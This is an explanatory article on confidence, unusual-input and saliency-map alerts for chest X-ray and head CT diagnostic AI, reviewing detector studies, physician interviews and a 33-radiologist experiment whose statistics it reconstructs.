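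Detectors work best when the image is the wrong type. *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities* (2026) tested a network trained on other types of medical image with chest X-rays. When the detection methods were set to accept 95% of familiar images, Mahalanobis distance flagged every X-ray, softmax confidence flagged 65.8% and the energy score flagged 57.3%. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) reports near-perfect detection when a model for outlining lung tumours received CT scans of patients with kidney or pancreas disease. On two sets of chest CT scans from outside the model's lung-cancer data, the AUROC was 95.8% and 93.3%.

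Small objects in an otherwise normal image cause a different difficulty. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on skin images, industrial photographs and chest X-rays with small squares added. Most detectors did worse when the object looked unlike the part of the image the model had learnt to use. For a model trained on reddish skin lesions, Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink marks than for black ones, although one would expect black ink to stand out more. Anthony and colleagues suggest that the colour change falls along directions in which the features of training images already vary a lot, and Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight.

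These tests all measure whether a detector recognises unusual images, but the first premise is about errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) comes closer to testing that premise. It takes classifiers for three lung findings on three public datasets and compares their diagnostic AUROC on the images a detector flags with their AUROC on the whole test set, which ranged from 74% to 92%. On average, AUROC was 10.3 points lower on the images flagged by the paper's own method, which groups images by their spectral patterns. It was 7.7 and 5.3 points lower for two established detectors, one of them based on Mahalanobis distance. The classifiers were usually still a good deal better than guessing on the flagged X-rays.

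As of late 2026, a detector that uses the network's features can be expected to reject the wrong type of scan and flag most children's X-rays. It can't be relied on to catch an unfamiliar disease or a modest change of equipment, even when these make the AI less accurate. The evidence for unusual-input alerts is therefore stronger for children's X-rays, as in the mock-ups, than for the differences between hospitals that a department is more likely to encounter.

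### Five models that check a sixth

Most of these methods require access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to the hospitals that buy their products. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't need this access. The Ensembled Monitoring Model, developed at Stanford, consists of five neural networks trained for the same task as the commercial product, in this case detecting bleeding inside the skull on a CT scan. Each network gives its own yes/no answer, and the number that agree with the product measures confidence in its answer.

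The five networks differ in architecture but all learnt from the same public dataset of 18,370 scans. Fang and colleagues tested them alongside a detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration on 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed a haemorrhage. With advice from radiologists, they looked at how accurate the product was at each level of agreement and defined three categories:

| Networks that agree with the product | Product's answer is "haemorrhage" | Product's answer is "no haemorrhage" |
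|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased confidence | Increased confidence |
| 3 or 4 | Similar confidence | Similar confidence |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased confidence | Similar confidence |
| 0 | Decreased confidence | Decreased confidence |

"Similar" means that the radiologist should trust the product about as much as they would without the monitor. The cut-offs are relative to this product, and they differ for its positive and negative answers. If only one network agrees with a negative answer, the monitor does not lower the radiologist's confidence.

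The product was wrong less often when all five networks agreed with it, which is direct evidence for the first premise. It was wrong on 138 of 1,617 scans (8.5%) when all five agreed, and on 454 of 1,302 (35%) when at least one disagreed.

But all five networks agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 errors, almost a quarter. These were mostly very faint haemorrhages, or features such as calcifications and tumours that look like blood. The paper's counts imply that 117 of them were missed haemorrhages, or 12% of the 964 scans on which the product and all five networks found no haemorrhage. That share is high partly because haemorrhages were so common in the test. In a hospital where 15% of scans show a haemorrhage, it would fall to about 3%, or one patient in 34, compared with 7% for all of the product's negative answers. The "increased confidence" category would then be justified on average.

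More networks and more training scans generally made the monitor better at finding errors, though the benefit of extra scans levelled off after about 10,000. It is unclear how far these changes could reduce the unanimous errors. Networks that learn the same task from similar scans are likely to make errors on the same scans. The product may have been trained on the same public dataset as the monitor's networks, but the manufacturer does not disclose its training data. The monitor also has no separate test for unusual input, so no alert will appear if all six models respond to an unfamiliar scan in the same way.

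Fang and colleagues estimated how much a warning of decreased confidence could help. The accuracy of the product's positive answers would rise by 4.7% in relative terms where 30% of scans show a haemorrhage and by 38% where 5% do, with false-alarm rates below 1%. The accuracy of its negative answers would rise by 3.4% and 0.4% respectively. These figures are an upper limit on the benefit of the warnings because they assume that radiologists correct every error the monitor flags. No radiologists read scans with the monitor in the study.

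### A confidence score from the manufacturer

A manufacturer can build a confidence score into its product. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, tested a Siemens haemorrhage-detection prototype at the University Hospital of Würzburg. Its score combines two measures. The first reflects how close the prediction is to the decision threshold, much like softmax confidence after calibration. The second estimates the model's internal uncertainty using Dempster–Shafer theory, which represents how much evidence is lacking as well as which conclusion the evidence supports. The software converts the result to a scale from 50% to 100%.

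The prototype missed 20 haemorrhages and raised 101 false positives on 2,960 scans of adults, 10.6% of which showed a haemorrhage. Tombach and colleagues then tried cut-offs from 55% to 100% for the prototype's score and treated every case below the cut-off as suspicious, whatever the prototype's answer. They judged 60% the most useful cut-off, which raised the area under the curve from 0.797 to 0.865 (p = 0.018). Such low scores were rare on scans the prototype called negative, so radiologists would have had to review only 73 more scans, about 2.5% of the total.

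The gain in detected haemorrhages was small, and the paper's figures for it conflict, with seven more true positives but only three fewer false negatives. Even the improved area under the curve is puzzling, because the prototype's sensitivity of 93.6% and specificity of 96.2% would suggest a value of around 0.95. Perhaps the reported areas describe how well the confidence score alone separates the cases. Tombach and colleagues also chose the cut-off and measured its benefit on the same scans, which tends to overstate the benefit. They call for the cut-off to be re-evaluated at other sites.

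The reference standard may hide some of the errors that matter most for an alert, because an additional radiologist checked a scan only when the original report and the AI disagreed. A haemorrhage that both had missed therefore counted as a correct negative. Every scan also came from one scanner model with a standard protocol, so the study provides evidence about uncertain output but almost none about unusual input.

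### Unusual saliency maps

A system can flag an unusual saliency map by measuring how much of the map's colour falls inside the lungs. Software can outline the lungs, add up the map's values inside and outside the outline, and trigger an alert when less than half of the total lies inside. Developers could instead collect maps from ordinary cases and set the threshold to flag the 5% with the smallest share inside the lungs, or they could apply Mahalanobis distance to the whole map.

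An anatomical rule and a statistical one can disagree because, as with confidence, a map can be usual for the model and still be a reason for doubt. Suppose that many of the pneumonia X-rays in the training data had a hospital's marker in one corner, and the model learnt to use it. A statistical rule might accept a map with colour over that corner, because such maps would be common for this model, but an anatomical rule would flag it.

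Researchers have combined explanations with anomaly detection in other ways. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* (2025) uses class activation maps, a common type of saliency map, to detect unusual images. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, start from a network that tries to rebuild its own input, on the assumption that it rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly. They weight the error on each part of the input by how much that part influenced the prediction:

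**uncertainty = sum over all parts of (influence × rebuilding error)**

A badly reconstructed corner of an image then adds little to the estimated uncertainty if the prediction did not depend on it. The method can also indicate where the uncertainty comes from. In one wrong prediction of lung cancer from patient records, it attributed the largest share to the entry "smoker: yes", and an oncologist remarked that one would need to know how much the patient smoked. But the method was barely better at identifying wrong predictions than entropy, a simple measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. For lung cancer, its AUROC was 83.5% against 81.4% for entropy, a difference well within the margin of error. For colorectal cancer, both methods scored 81.2%.

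Doubts about saliency maps also apply to any alert that relies on them. When a saliency method locates disease poorly, as some did in the review described earlier, the model may have relied on something other than the disease, which would justify an alert. The map may instead misrepresent what the model relied on, and an alert could then lead a radiologist to discount a sound prediction. Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline of the disease can't distinguish these cases, because nobody knows independently which parts of the image the model used.

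Another check is to scramble the model's learnt weights and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be a good guide to what the model learnt, and may just trace edges in the image. A map that passes this check isn't necessarily a good sign that the answer is correct. A model can mark the right opacity and still mistake fluid from heart failure for pneumonia, or mark the neck and be right by luck. To support the first premise, developers would need to compare how often the AI is wrong when its map looks unusual with how often it is wrong when the map doesn't.

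## What radiologists and other physicians said about four alerts

Radensky and colleagues used mock-ups of a clinical decision support system, rather than a working detector, to find out whether physicians would want anomaly alerts. They picked the unusual cases themselves and interviewed four radiologists and four other physicians who regularly evaluate chest X-rays. The non-radiologists wanted all four alerts, but the alert for high confidence was the only one the radiologists clearly wanted.

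### Eight physicians and 26 X-rays

Each session was a video call of about 50 minutes. The interviewer shared a screen with an X-ray on the left and the AI's suggestion on the right. After going through two practice cases with the answers, the interviewer asked the physician to decide whether each of 24 patients had pneumonia. The physicians described their reasoning aloud as they worked. For some X-rays, the interviewer also showed a second, more detailed version of the alert and asked for a reaction.

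After the last X-ray, the physicians described how they had used the AI and when they had felt inclined to challenge it. They then completed a survey rating their experience on 7-point scales, and finally discussed each alert. This order kept the long discussion from influencing the ratings.

The predictions came from a neural network that other researchers had trained, and the X-rays from a public collection that radiologists had labelled for possible pneumonia. The model rarely missed pneumonia but falsely reported it in about four in ten patients without it. The physicians seemed to mind false positives less than missed cases. When the model predicted pneumonia, the mock-ups included a saliency map made with Grad-CAM++. This method combines the patterns that a late layer of the network detects, giving the most weight to those that raise the score for the predicted class.

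| Alert | Cases the team chose | Other physicians | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Predictions at 97% to 99% | Wanted it | Wanted it |
| Low confidence | Predictions at 53% to 55% | Wanted it | Preferred it to the two below, but did not clearly want it |
| Unusual input | X-rays that looked like children's | Wanted it | Did not clearly want it |
| Unusual explanation | Saliency maps focused outside the lungs | Wanted it | Did not clearly want it |

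The interviewer warned the physicians that anomalies would appear more often than in practice. The physicians learned only at the end that the study was about their reactions to the alerts, and that the team had manipulated some of the output (it altered one example) to cover the situations it wanted to ask about.

### High confidence as a reason to ask someone else

A high-confidence alert matters most when the physician disagrees with the AI. One use mentioned in the interviews was to prompt the physician to seek a third opinion, in addition to their own and the AI's. Arguments for anomaly alerts usually assume that the physician will either keep or abandon an answer, so this is a somewhat different way for an alert to help.

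It could work well. In the earlier worked example, the high-confidence alert appeared on 100 of every 1,000 cases. The reader disagreed with the AI on about 17 of these, and the AI was right in 14 or 15 of the disagreements. A colleague who is right 85% of the time would also settle 14 or 15 of them correctly, if the colleague's errors were unrelated to those of the reader and the AI. The department would get nearly the same benefit as if the reader had deferred to the AI, but would need about 17 extra readings. In practice the benefit would probably be smaller, because an X-ray that misled one physician may well mislead another.

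A fear of being pushed towards the AI's answer also came up in the interviews. The mock-ups gave some reason for this, since they showed the AI's suggestion next to the X-ray from the start, and the physicians could not reach their own conclusion first. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about chest X-ray software. The radiologists all used such software daily, and many wanted to look at the original image before they switched on the AI's overlay. One said that some doctors accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong, because they are afraid to argue with it. A green box around the answer could make this worse in the few cases where the AI is both confident and wrong.

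A high-confidence alert may add little for radiologists who already form their own diagnosis before consulting the AI. Several radiologists in Thailand said they read the film, formed a preliminary diagnosis, consulted the AI and then went back to the film to compare. If the AI marked something they had not expected, they looked at that spot again. A disagreement was therefore enough to make them reconsider, whatever the AI's confidence. The alert could at most show them which disagreements deserve more time than usual.

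### Low confidence, and whether a warning is an excuse

The low-confidence alert appeared next to a figure of 53% to 55%. A physician who remembers that the scale starts at 50% can see that the model was almost undecided, but one who assumes it starts at zero may think the model was moderately sure. The red box would correct that misreading. Radensky and colleagues explained the scale before the first X-ray, so their participants may have needed the correction less than physicians who see the figure without instruction.

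Even radiologists can find such figures puzzling. *CheXplain* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system designed to help physicians understand AI analysis of chest X-rays. A radiologist who worked with the researchers on an early prototype asked, "Why AI is only 90% sure, why is it not 100% sure?" The researchers responded by showing a row of X-rays with the same finding, sorted by the probability the model gave each. A physician could see, for example, that an X-ray with an 80% probability of oedema (fluid in the lungs) looked much like one close to 100%. This display shows what a figure looks like in other patients, whereas an alert classifies the figure as high or low for the model.

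Radensky and colleagues' participants disagreed about warnings that lower confidence in the AI. One saw such a warning as an excuse and complained that it was a nuisance, while another trusted the AI more because it disclosed a fault.

The complaint is understandable, because the mock-ups gave the physician an answer along with a reason to doubt it. She still had to read the X-ray, and she had to interpret the warning as well. But physicians also dislike software that never indicates uncertainty. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), a radiologist objected that "the software will never say that it doesn't know" and will always provide an answer. Physicians in that study worried that a definite answer could create a false impression of certainty when they themselves would consider several possibilities. These complaints are compatible,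 because a physician may want software that can withhold an answer and still dislike getting an answer with a disclaimer.

The participant whose trust rose shows why trust and reliance need separate measures. A warning should lead the reader to rely less on the flagged answer, but it can also make the system seem more trustworthy, so the reader may follow unflagged answers more readily. That would be reasonable if unflagged answers were better than average, as they were in the Stanford test when all five monitoring networks agreed with the haemorrhage detector. But in the interviews, the team had selected the unusual cases by hand, so the participant had no basis for judging how reliable the AI was without an alert.

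The harm from ignoring a low-confidence alert also depends on the AI's answer. If a "no pneumonia" answer is wrong, an infection may go untreated. If a "pneumonia" answer is wrong, the patient may get unnecessary antibiotics. Physicians who prefer false positives to missed cases have more use for the alert when the answer is "no pneumonia". The mock-ups used the same red box for both answers.

### Unusual images and saliency maps

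The radiologists were less interested in the alerts about the input and the explanation. Radensky and colleagues left both out of their follow-up experiment, partly for this reason and partly because the designs seemed to need much more work.

One difficulty is that a physician can often see the anomaly without help. Anyone who reads chest X-rays will notice when a saliency map highlights the neck. A radiologist will also recognise a child's chest, so the alert adds only that the model was trained on few such images. That is useful, but it doesn't show how much less accurate the model is on children, or whether it tends to miss disease or report disease that isn't there. The physicians had little other information for the child-like X-rays in the mock-ups, because the prediction was always "no pneumonia" and came without a saliency map.

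The radiologists whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed wanted to know the software's sensitivity and specificity and which findings it handles well or poorly. They also complained about its repeated errors, such as mistaking a nipple shadow or an ECG lead for disease. Requests for a description of the training data came mainly from the AI experts. A message that the model misses more small nodules in children than in adults would probably be more useful to a radiologist than a message that the image is unusual, but the developers would first have to measure the difference.

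The alert about the explanation also leaves physicians unable to tell whether an unusual map is a reason to discount the prediction or the map itself. One of the AI experts in Thailand warned of a related problem with ordinary displays, where a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place.

### More detail mostly did not help

The detailed versions of the alerts included example images, an idea that Radensky and colleagues took from *CheXplain*. The extra detail usually did not help the physicians, even though physicians had rated image comparisons the most helpful features in *CheXplain*.

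Xie and colleagues first surveyed 38 radiologists and 39 referring physicians, who send patients for imaging. Both groups said that radiologists most often explain their conclusions by comparing an X-ray with the patient's earlier images or with another type of scan. Xie and colleagues then worked with three physicians on a prototype and tested a fuller version with six other people (three paediatricians, one internist and two medical students). The six could compare a region of the X-ray with normal and abnormal examples, look at the patient's earlier X-rays, or see other patients with the same finding. They rated these comparisons above the features that linked findings to diagnoses and those that filtered the information.

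The comparisons in *CheXplain* gave physicians evidence about the patient. If the AI reported an enlarged heart, they could look at examples of hearts with and without enlargement and judge for themselves. Xie and colleagues call this justification, meaning support for the AI's conclusion from information outside the image. They distinguish it from explanation, which describes how the AI reached its conclusion, and found that referring physicians often wanted justification. Example images in an anomaly alert instead support a statement about the model. A physician deciding whether a patient has pneumonia may have little use for a longer account of why the model is unsure.

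The tasks also differed. Xie and colleagues asked physicians to work out why the AI had reached its result and to rate how much each feature helped them understand it. Radensky and colleagues asked physicians to diagnose a series of X-rays, with less than two minutes for each, even before subtracting time for the interview. Physicians are likely to find more information helpful when working out an AI's reasoning and burdensome when making quick diagnoses. Even in *CheXplain*, some physicians wanted to see only the important findings when they were short of time, and two of the six wrongly believed that the AI had analysed the earlier X-rays displayed for comparison.

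Radiologists in Thailand also disliked crowded screens and long text. They most valued the heatmap and the confidence level, though some wanted the software to explain why it had flagged a region. Radensky and colleagues shortened the confidence alerts for their next experiment to reduce the mental effort of reading them, and later wondered whether this had made the alerts too easy to overlook.

### Whether to show an unreliable suggestion at all

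If an alert means that the AI is less likely to be right, a designer could show only the warning and leave out the AI's suggestion. The interviewer asked the physicians whether they would still want to see the suggestion if low confidence, unusual input and unusual explanations were all linked to lower accuracy, and they were split.

One participant in Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong's study recommended that the software either hide ambiguous findings, such as tuberculosis, or clearly mark them as uncertain. Radiologists usually need the patient's history as well as the image to assess such findings.

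Whether it is better to hide or show the AI's answer may depend on the alert. A model that gives a yes/no answer at 53% confidence is close to guessing if its confidence is calibrated, so hiding that answer loses very little and removes the risk that someone will follow it. Hiding every answer on children's X-rays could lose much more, because software for adults can still be right about most of those X-rays. The interviewer's question grouped the three warnings together, so a physician who would hide some suggestions and show others had to say so unprompted.

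### Why the non-radiologists wanted more alerts

Radensky and colleagues suggested that the non-radiologists valued the alerts more because they relied more on the AI. Someone who reads an X-ray with confidence can ignore a doubtful suggestion, so they have less need for an alert about it.

Other evidence makes this plausible. Participants in both of Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong's groups said that less experienced readers rely on AI more readily, and that highly experienced radiologists mostly use it for confirmation. But these were impressions of colleagues, and they compared junior with senior readers more than radiologists with other physicians. In *CheXplain*, however, only a third of the referring physicians said they would trust an AI radiologist, whereas 38 of 39 said they would be likely to trust a human one. Non-radiologists may therefore depend on help with X-rays without being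 inclined to take it from software. They can benefit when they do take it. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found a gain among non-radiologists that it did not clearly find among radiologists.

Radiologists' lower reliance on the AI may explain why they wanted fewer alerts, but it doesn't easily explain why they wanted the high-confidence alert. Radiologists who seldom follow the AI might find this alert especially useful because it identifies the disagreements in which they are most likely to be wrong. Most participants in Thailand thought that physicians more often trust AI too little than too much. If they are right, the high-confidence alert addresses the more common error.

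Radiologists may also have had less to learn from the other alerts, because they recognise a child's chest or a misplaced heatmap more easily than most physicians. This would explain their lukewarm response to the input and explanation alerts even if both groups relied on the AI equally. It explains their response to the low-confidence alert less well, because both groups could see the confidence figure.

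To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure how much each physician relied on the AI. The interviews could not measure the switch fraction, which is how often a physician switches to the AI's answer, because the physicians saw the AI's suggestion before giving their own answer. A later study could record each physician's answer before showing the AI's, calculate the switch fraction, and check whether physicians who switch more also want more alerts, both within each profession and between professions.

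Even if the explanation is correct, the physicians who most want the alerts may not benefit the most from them. Those who rely on the AI because they find X-rays difficult are less likely to outperform it on the flagged images, so a warning could lead them to replace a correct suggestion with a worse guess. The high-confidence alert carries less of this risk because it encourages them to follow the AI when it is probably right.

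The difference between the groups could also be due to chance. With four people in each group, a difference on any one alert would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all four in one group wanted it and nobody in the other did. Even if all four wanted an alert, the true share of such physicians who want it could still be only 40%. The eight participants also judged a limited set of X-rays outside their usual working environment, with no further information about the patients. They had to answer yes or no, although they said they would usually list possible diagnoses.

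The high frequency of anomalies could have affected physicians' preferences in either direction. Physicians who saw one alert after another may have tired of the alerts sooner than they would at work, or found them interesting because they were new and the session was short. The radiologists in Thailand read about 31 chest X-rays a day, so they would see an alert once or twice a day if it appeared on 5% of images. A reaction formed in 50 minutes may not predict how they would feel about the alert after a year.

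In the interviews, physicians described what they wanted and how they would use it, but the interviews did not test whether the alerts made their diagnoses more accurate. The preferences may also not be stable. When the same team later gave 33 radiologists one AI assistant with confidence alerts and one without, the radiologists showed no significant preference for either.

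## The experiment with 33 radiologists

The interviews didn't establish whether anomaly alerts make physicians more accurate, so Radensky and colleagues ran an experiment with 33 radiologists. They tested only the high- and low-confidence alerts, which radiologists in the interviews had preferred to the other two. Neither alert had a significant effect on accuracy, but the experiment was too small, and its X-rays too easy, to rule out a useful effect.

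Radensky and colleagues expected the high-confidence alert to affect accuracy only when the AI was right, and the low-confidence alert to affect it only when the AI was wrong. Such alerts would be ideal, because radiologists would follow more of the good advice, or less of the bad, without becoming less accurate in other cases. But a high-confidence alert that leads radiologists to accept more correct answers will probably lead them to accept some wrong ones too.

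### Finding X-rays that experts agree on

To score the radiologists, the team needed X-rays with reliable labels. At least one expert radiologist had already labelled each image in the public collection. The team asked two more radiologists, each with at least ten years of experience, to label 92 selected X-rays, and planned to keep the ones everyone agreed on. Agreement was very low, even after a meeting to discuss some of the disputed images.

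The team suspected that other experts would be more likely to agree about X-rays on which the first experts had agreed. Two additional experienced radiologists labelled 37 X-rays, and agreement was much higher. The team removed six that were still in dispute and two others that it had paired with one of the six, which left 29.

These 29 did not cover every combination of confidence and correctness that the design required, so the team added six synthetic examples, for a total of 35. They made these by taking agreed-upon X-rays and switching the AI's prediction between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". This probably made some of the AI's errors easier to spot than real ones. A model's real errors often occur on confusing images, whereas a switched prediction can put a wrong answer next to an image that the model had read correctly.

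Choosing images by agreement also tends to select easy ones. In a study of knee X-rays, Baltay and colleagues measured agreement among three experts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For a yes/no diagnosis, kappa was 0.38 on all 50 images and 0.52 on the 27 left after the panel set aside the indeterminate ones. Baltay and colleagues warn against treating the higher figure as the panel's overall reliability, because it leaves out the cases the experts found hardest.

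Radensky and colleagues also simplified the task through their choice of X-rays. The public collection they used has three labels: "pneumonia", "normal" and "lung opacity, abnormal". For patients without pneumonia, they used X-rays labelled "normal", except where the AI confidently and wrongly predicted pneumonia, because they had no normal X-rays with that error. The radiologists therefore mostly had to tell pneumonia from clear lungs, which is easier than telling it from the other conditions that cause opacities.

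### Nine X-rays with alerts and nine without

Each radiologist completed an online form, which took about 10 to 20 minutes in pilot runs. It began with a tutorial that explained the confidence scale and included an instruction to assume that every patient had a cough and a fever. Three practice X-rays with answers followed, including one that the AI got wrong. The radiologists then read nine X-rays with an AI assistant that gave confidence alerts and nine with one that did not. The team randomised which assistant came first.

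Both sets of nine had the same composition:

| AI's confidence | X-rays in each set | AI right | AI wrong | Shown with an alert in the alert set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (69% to 87%) | 5 | 5 | 0 | No |
| High (96% or 99%) | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Low (51% or 56%) | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

For every X-ray in the alert set, the other set contained a different X-ray on which the AI had the same level of confidence and made the same kind of prediction, such as a false positive. Each radiologist therefore saw only one flagged X-ray of each type (for example, one on which the AI was highly confident and wrong) and one unflagged X-ray to compare it with.

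The radiologists first read each X-ray without the AI's output, and could zoom in or invert the colours. They rated their agreement with the statement "This patient has a lung opacity suspicious for pneumonia" on a 7-point scale. They then saw the same page with the AI's prediction, its confidence and, if it predicted pneumonia, a saliency map, and rated their agreement again. The team used this scale instead of the yes/no question from the interviews because physicians had said they usually list possible diagnoses.

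All but one of the 33 radiologists had at least a year's experience with chest X-rays, and 13 had more than ten years. Twenty-one read them daily. The team excluded two other participants who failed a check on whether they understood the tutorial.

The AI was right on all five X-rays without an alert and on two of the four with one, whichever type of alert was shown. A well-calibrated model would be wrong on only a few in a hundred of the answers it gave with 96% to 99% confidence. The even split between right and wrong answers let the team test whether a high-confidence alert misleads radiologists, but a radiologist who accepted every answer with that alert would be wrong half the time. The experiment therefore can't show whether the alert would raise accuracy in practice, where confident answers should usually be right.

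The alerts were also frequent, appearing on four in nine X-rays. Of the two high-confidence X-rays in each set, one was in the top 5% of the model's confidence distribution on its training data and the other only in the top 20%. The low-confidence X-rays were chosen the same way from the bottom of the distribution. If a hospital used the 20% cut-offs, about two in five cases would carry an alert, and it is hard to call that many cases anomalies.

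### The results and the test behind them

Radensky and colleagues measured how much closer each radiologist's rating moved to the correct answer after the AI's suggestion appeared. If the patient had pneumonia, a change from 2 to 3 counted as one point closer. They also treated any rating on the correct side of the scale as correct and a rating of 4, the midpoint, as always incorrect. For each of the four types of flagged X-ray, they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare how far each radiologist's rating moved toward the correct answer with and without the alert.

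In the procedure described in LibreTexts' *Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test*, the researcher subtracts one of each person's two scores from the other and drops anyone whose difference is zero. The researcher then ranks the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs, and gives tied differences the average of their ranks. Finally, the researcher adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If the alert has no effect, the two sums should be similar.

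Suppose only three radiologists moved by different amounts with and without the alert, and their differences were +1, +2 and +2. The ranks are 1, 2.5 and 2.5. The positive ranks add to 6 and the negative ones to 0. Radensky and colleagues report the sum of the positive ranks for each comparison as V, its name in the statistical software R.

The researchers ran four tests, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by four, up to a maximum of 1. This guards against getting a "significant" result by chance from running several tests.

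| Flagged X-ray | V | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence, AI right | 6 | 0.69 |
| High confidence, AI wrong | 3 | 0.93 |
| Low confidence, AI wrong | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Low confidence, AI right | 10.5 | 1.0 |

None of the four results is close to significance, even without the correction. Dividing the corrected p-values by four gives uncorrected values of about 0.17 and 0.23 for the high-confidence alerts and at least about 0.25 for the low-confidence ones.

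The radiologists also rated, on a 7-point scale, whether they would use each assistant if it were available. The median was 4 for the assistant with alerts and 3 for the one without, but the difference was not significant (V = 24, p = 0.44). Radensky and colleagues note that this result contradicts the generally positive reactions in the interviews. They add that the radiologists had to rate both alerts together, so they may still have liked the high-confidence alert more than the low-confidence one.

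For two of the four hypotheses, the team predicted a non-significant result. Such a result doesn't confirm these hypotheses, because an experiment too small to detect an effect will also give one.

### How few radiologists scored differently

The reported V and p values suggest that, in each of the four comparisons, fewer than ten of the 33 radiologists scored differently with and without the alert. Radensky and colleagues don't report these counts.

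Most of the radiologists must have had a score difference of zero, because the p-values are large even though V is only between 3 and 10.5. If all 33 had nonzero differences and the alert had no effect, V would average 33 × 34 / 4 = 280.5. A V as low as 3 to 10.5 would then mean that almost all the differences were in the same direction, and the p-values would be tiny.

A more exact estimate depends on how the software calculated p. According to the R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, older versions of R use a normal approximation when some differences are tied. StatsDirect's *Wilcoxon's Signed Ranks Test* confirms that these versions drop the zeros and apply a continuity correction, which moves V half a point towards its expected value. For n radiologists with a non-zero difference, the approximation uses

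**expected V = n(n + 1) / 4**

**variance of V = n(n + 1)(2n + 1) / 24 − sum of (t³ − t) / 48**

where t is the number of differences in each tied group.

V = 6 is consistent with a test on three radiologists. V would then have an expected value of 3 and, with two of the differences tied, a variance of 3.5 − 0.125 = 3.375, for a standard deviation of 1.84. The observed V is 3 above the expected value. The continuity correction reduces this to 2.5, or 1.36 standard deviations, which gives p = 0.174. Multiplying by four gives the reported 0.69.

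For V = 3, the result fits five radiologists if their differences were all the same size. The expected value is then 7.5 and the variance is 13.75 − 2.5 = 11.25. After the continuity correction, V is 4 below its expected value, or 1.19 standard deviations. This gives p = 0.233, or 0.93 after multiplying by four. No other number of radiologists reproduces either reported p-value.

The other two p-values are at the maximum of 1.0, so they give only a range for the number of radiologists. A V of 7.5 fits four to seven, because the ranks of three add up to only 6, and with eight the corrected p would be no more than 0.65. By the same reasoning, a V of 10.5 fits five to eight.

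| Flagged X-ray | Radiologists who scored differently (inferred) | Radiologists with no difference (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence, AI right | 3 | 30 |
| High confidence, AI wrong | 5 | 28 |
| Low confidence, AI wrong | 4 to 7 | 26 to 29 |
| Low confidence, AI right | 5 to 8 | 25 to 28 |

Only 17 to 23 of the 132 matched pairs of readings contributed to the tests. By the same analysis, the preference result is consistent with either 8 or 11 radiologists having rated the two assistants differently.

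A radiologist with a difference of zero may still have been influenced by the AI. She may have moved her rating by one point both with and without the alert. If the team disregarded changes within the correct side of the scale, such as from 5 to 6, she could also have become more certain without affecting her score. But most often, she had probably already made up her mind and changed neither rating.

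With so few differences, most of the comparisons could hardly have reached significance. After the Bonferroni correction, a result needs an uncorrected p below 0.0125. If n radiologists score differently, all in the same direction, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.25 for three, 0.0625 for five and 0.0156 for seven. A comparison therefore needs at least eight radiologists who score differently to reach significance.

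The experiment still has some value, because only three of the 33 radiologists scored differently. If the alerts had a large effect on most radiologists, many more would have scored differently, and mostly in the same direction. A moderate effect remains possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the true share who would score differently runs from about 2% to 24%.

In the reconstruction, the high-confidence alert may have changed how often a few radiologists followed the AI, regardless of whether it was right. When the AI was right, a V of 6 from three radiologists means that all three scores differed in the same direction. When it was wrong, a V of 3 from five means that one score differed in that direction and four in the other. If the team subtracted the score without the alert from the score with it, all three did better with the alert when the AI was right, but only one did better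 and four did worse when it was wrong. The alert may then have made a few people follow the AI more often. If the team subtracted the other way round, it may have made them follow the AI less often. Either pattern could easily be due to chance with so few people, and neither is evidence that the alert helped radiologists to tell good advice from bad.

### How large an effect to expect

On average, the radiologists' first answers were correct for 7 of the 8 X-rays on which the AI's confidence was unusually high or low (four with alerts and four without), so the AI had little to correct. If the errors were spread evenly over the types of X-ray, about four of the 33 radiologists would initially be wrong on the flagged X-ray where the AI was highly confident and right. The high-confidence alert could have improved the final diagnosis only for those four.

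Applying the accuracy formula given earlier to each comparison separately shows how small the effects were likely to be. Suppose the low-confidence alert makes radiologists ten percentage points more likely to keep their own answer when they disagree with the AI, and the high-confidence alert makes them ten points less likely to keep it.

| Flagged X-ray | Radiologists who disagree with the AI at first, out of 33 | Expected change in correct final answers |
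|---|---|---|
| High confidence, AI right | about 4 | +0.4 |
| High confidence, AI wrong | about 29 | −2.9 |
| Low confidence, AI wrong | about 29 | +2.9 |
| Low confidence, AI right | about 4 | −0.4 |

The largest effects amount to about three radiologists, and the smallest to less than half of one. To save eight correct answers when the AI was wrong, the low-confidence alert would have to make radiologists 28 percentage points more likely to keep their answers. The high-confidence alert could not lead to eight corrections, because only about four radiologists had an answer to correct. The 7-point scale can also register smaller changes of mind, but it seems to have registered few, based on the reconstructed numbers.

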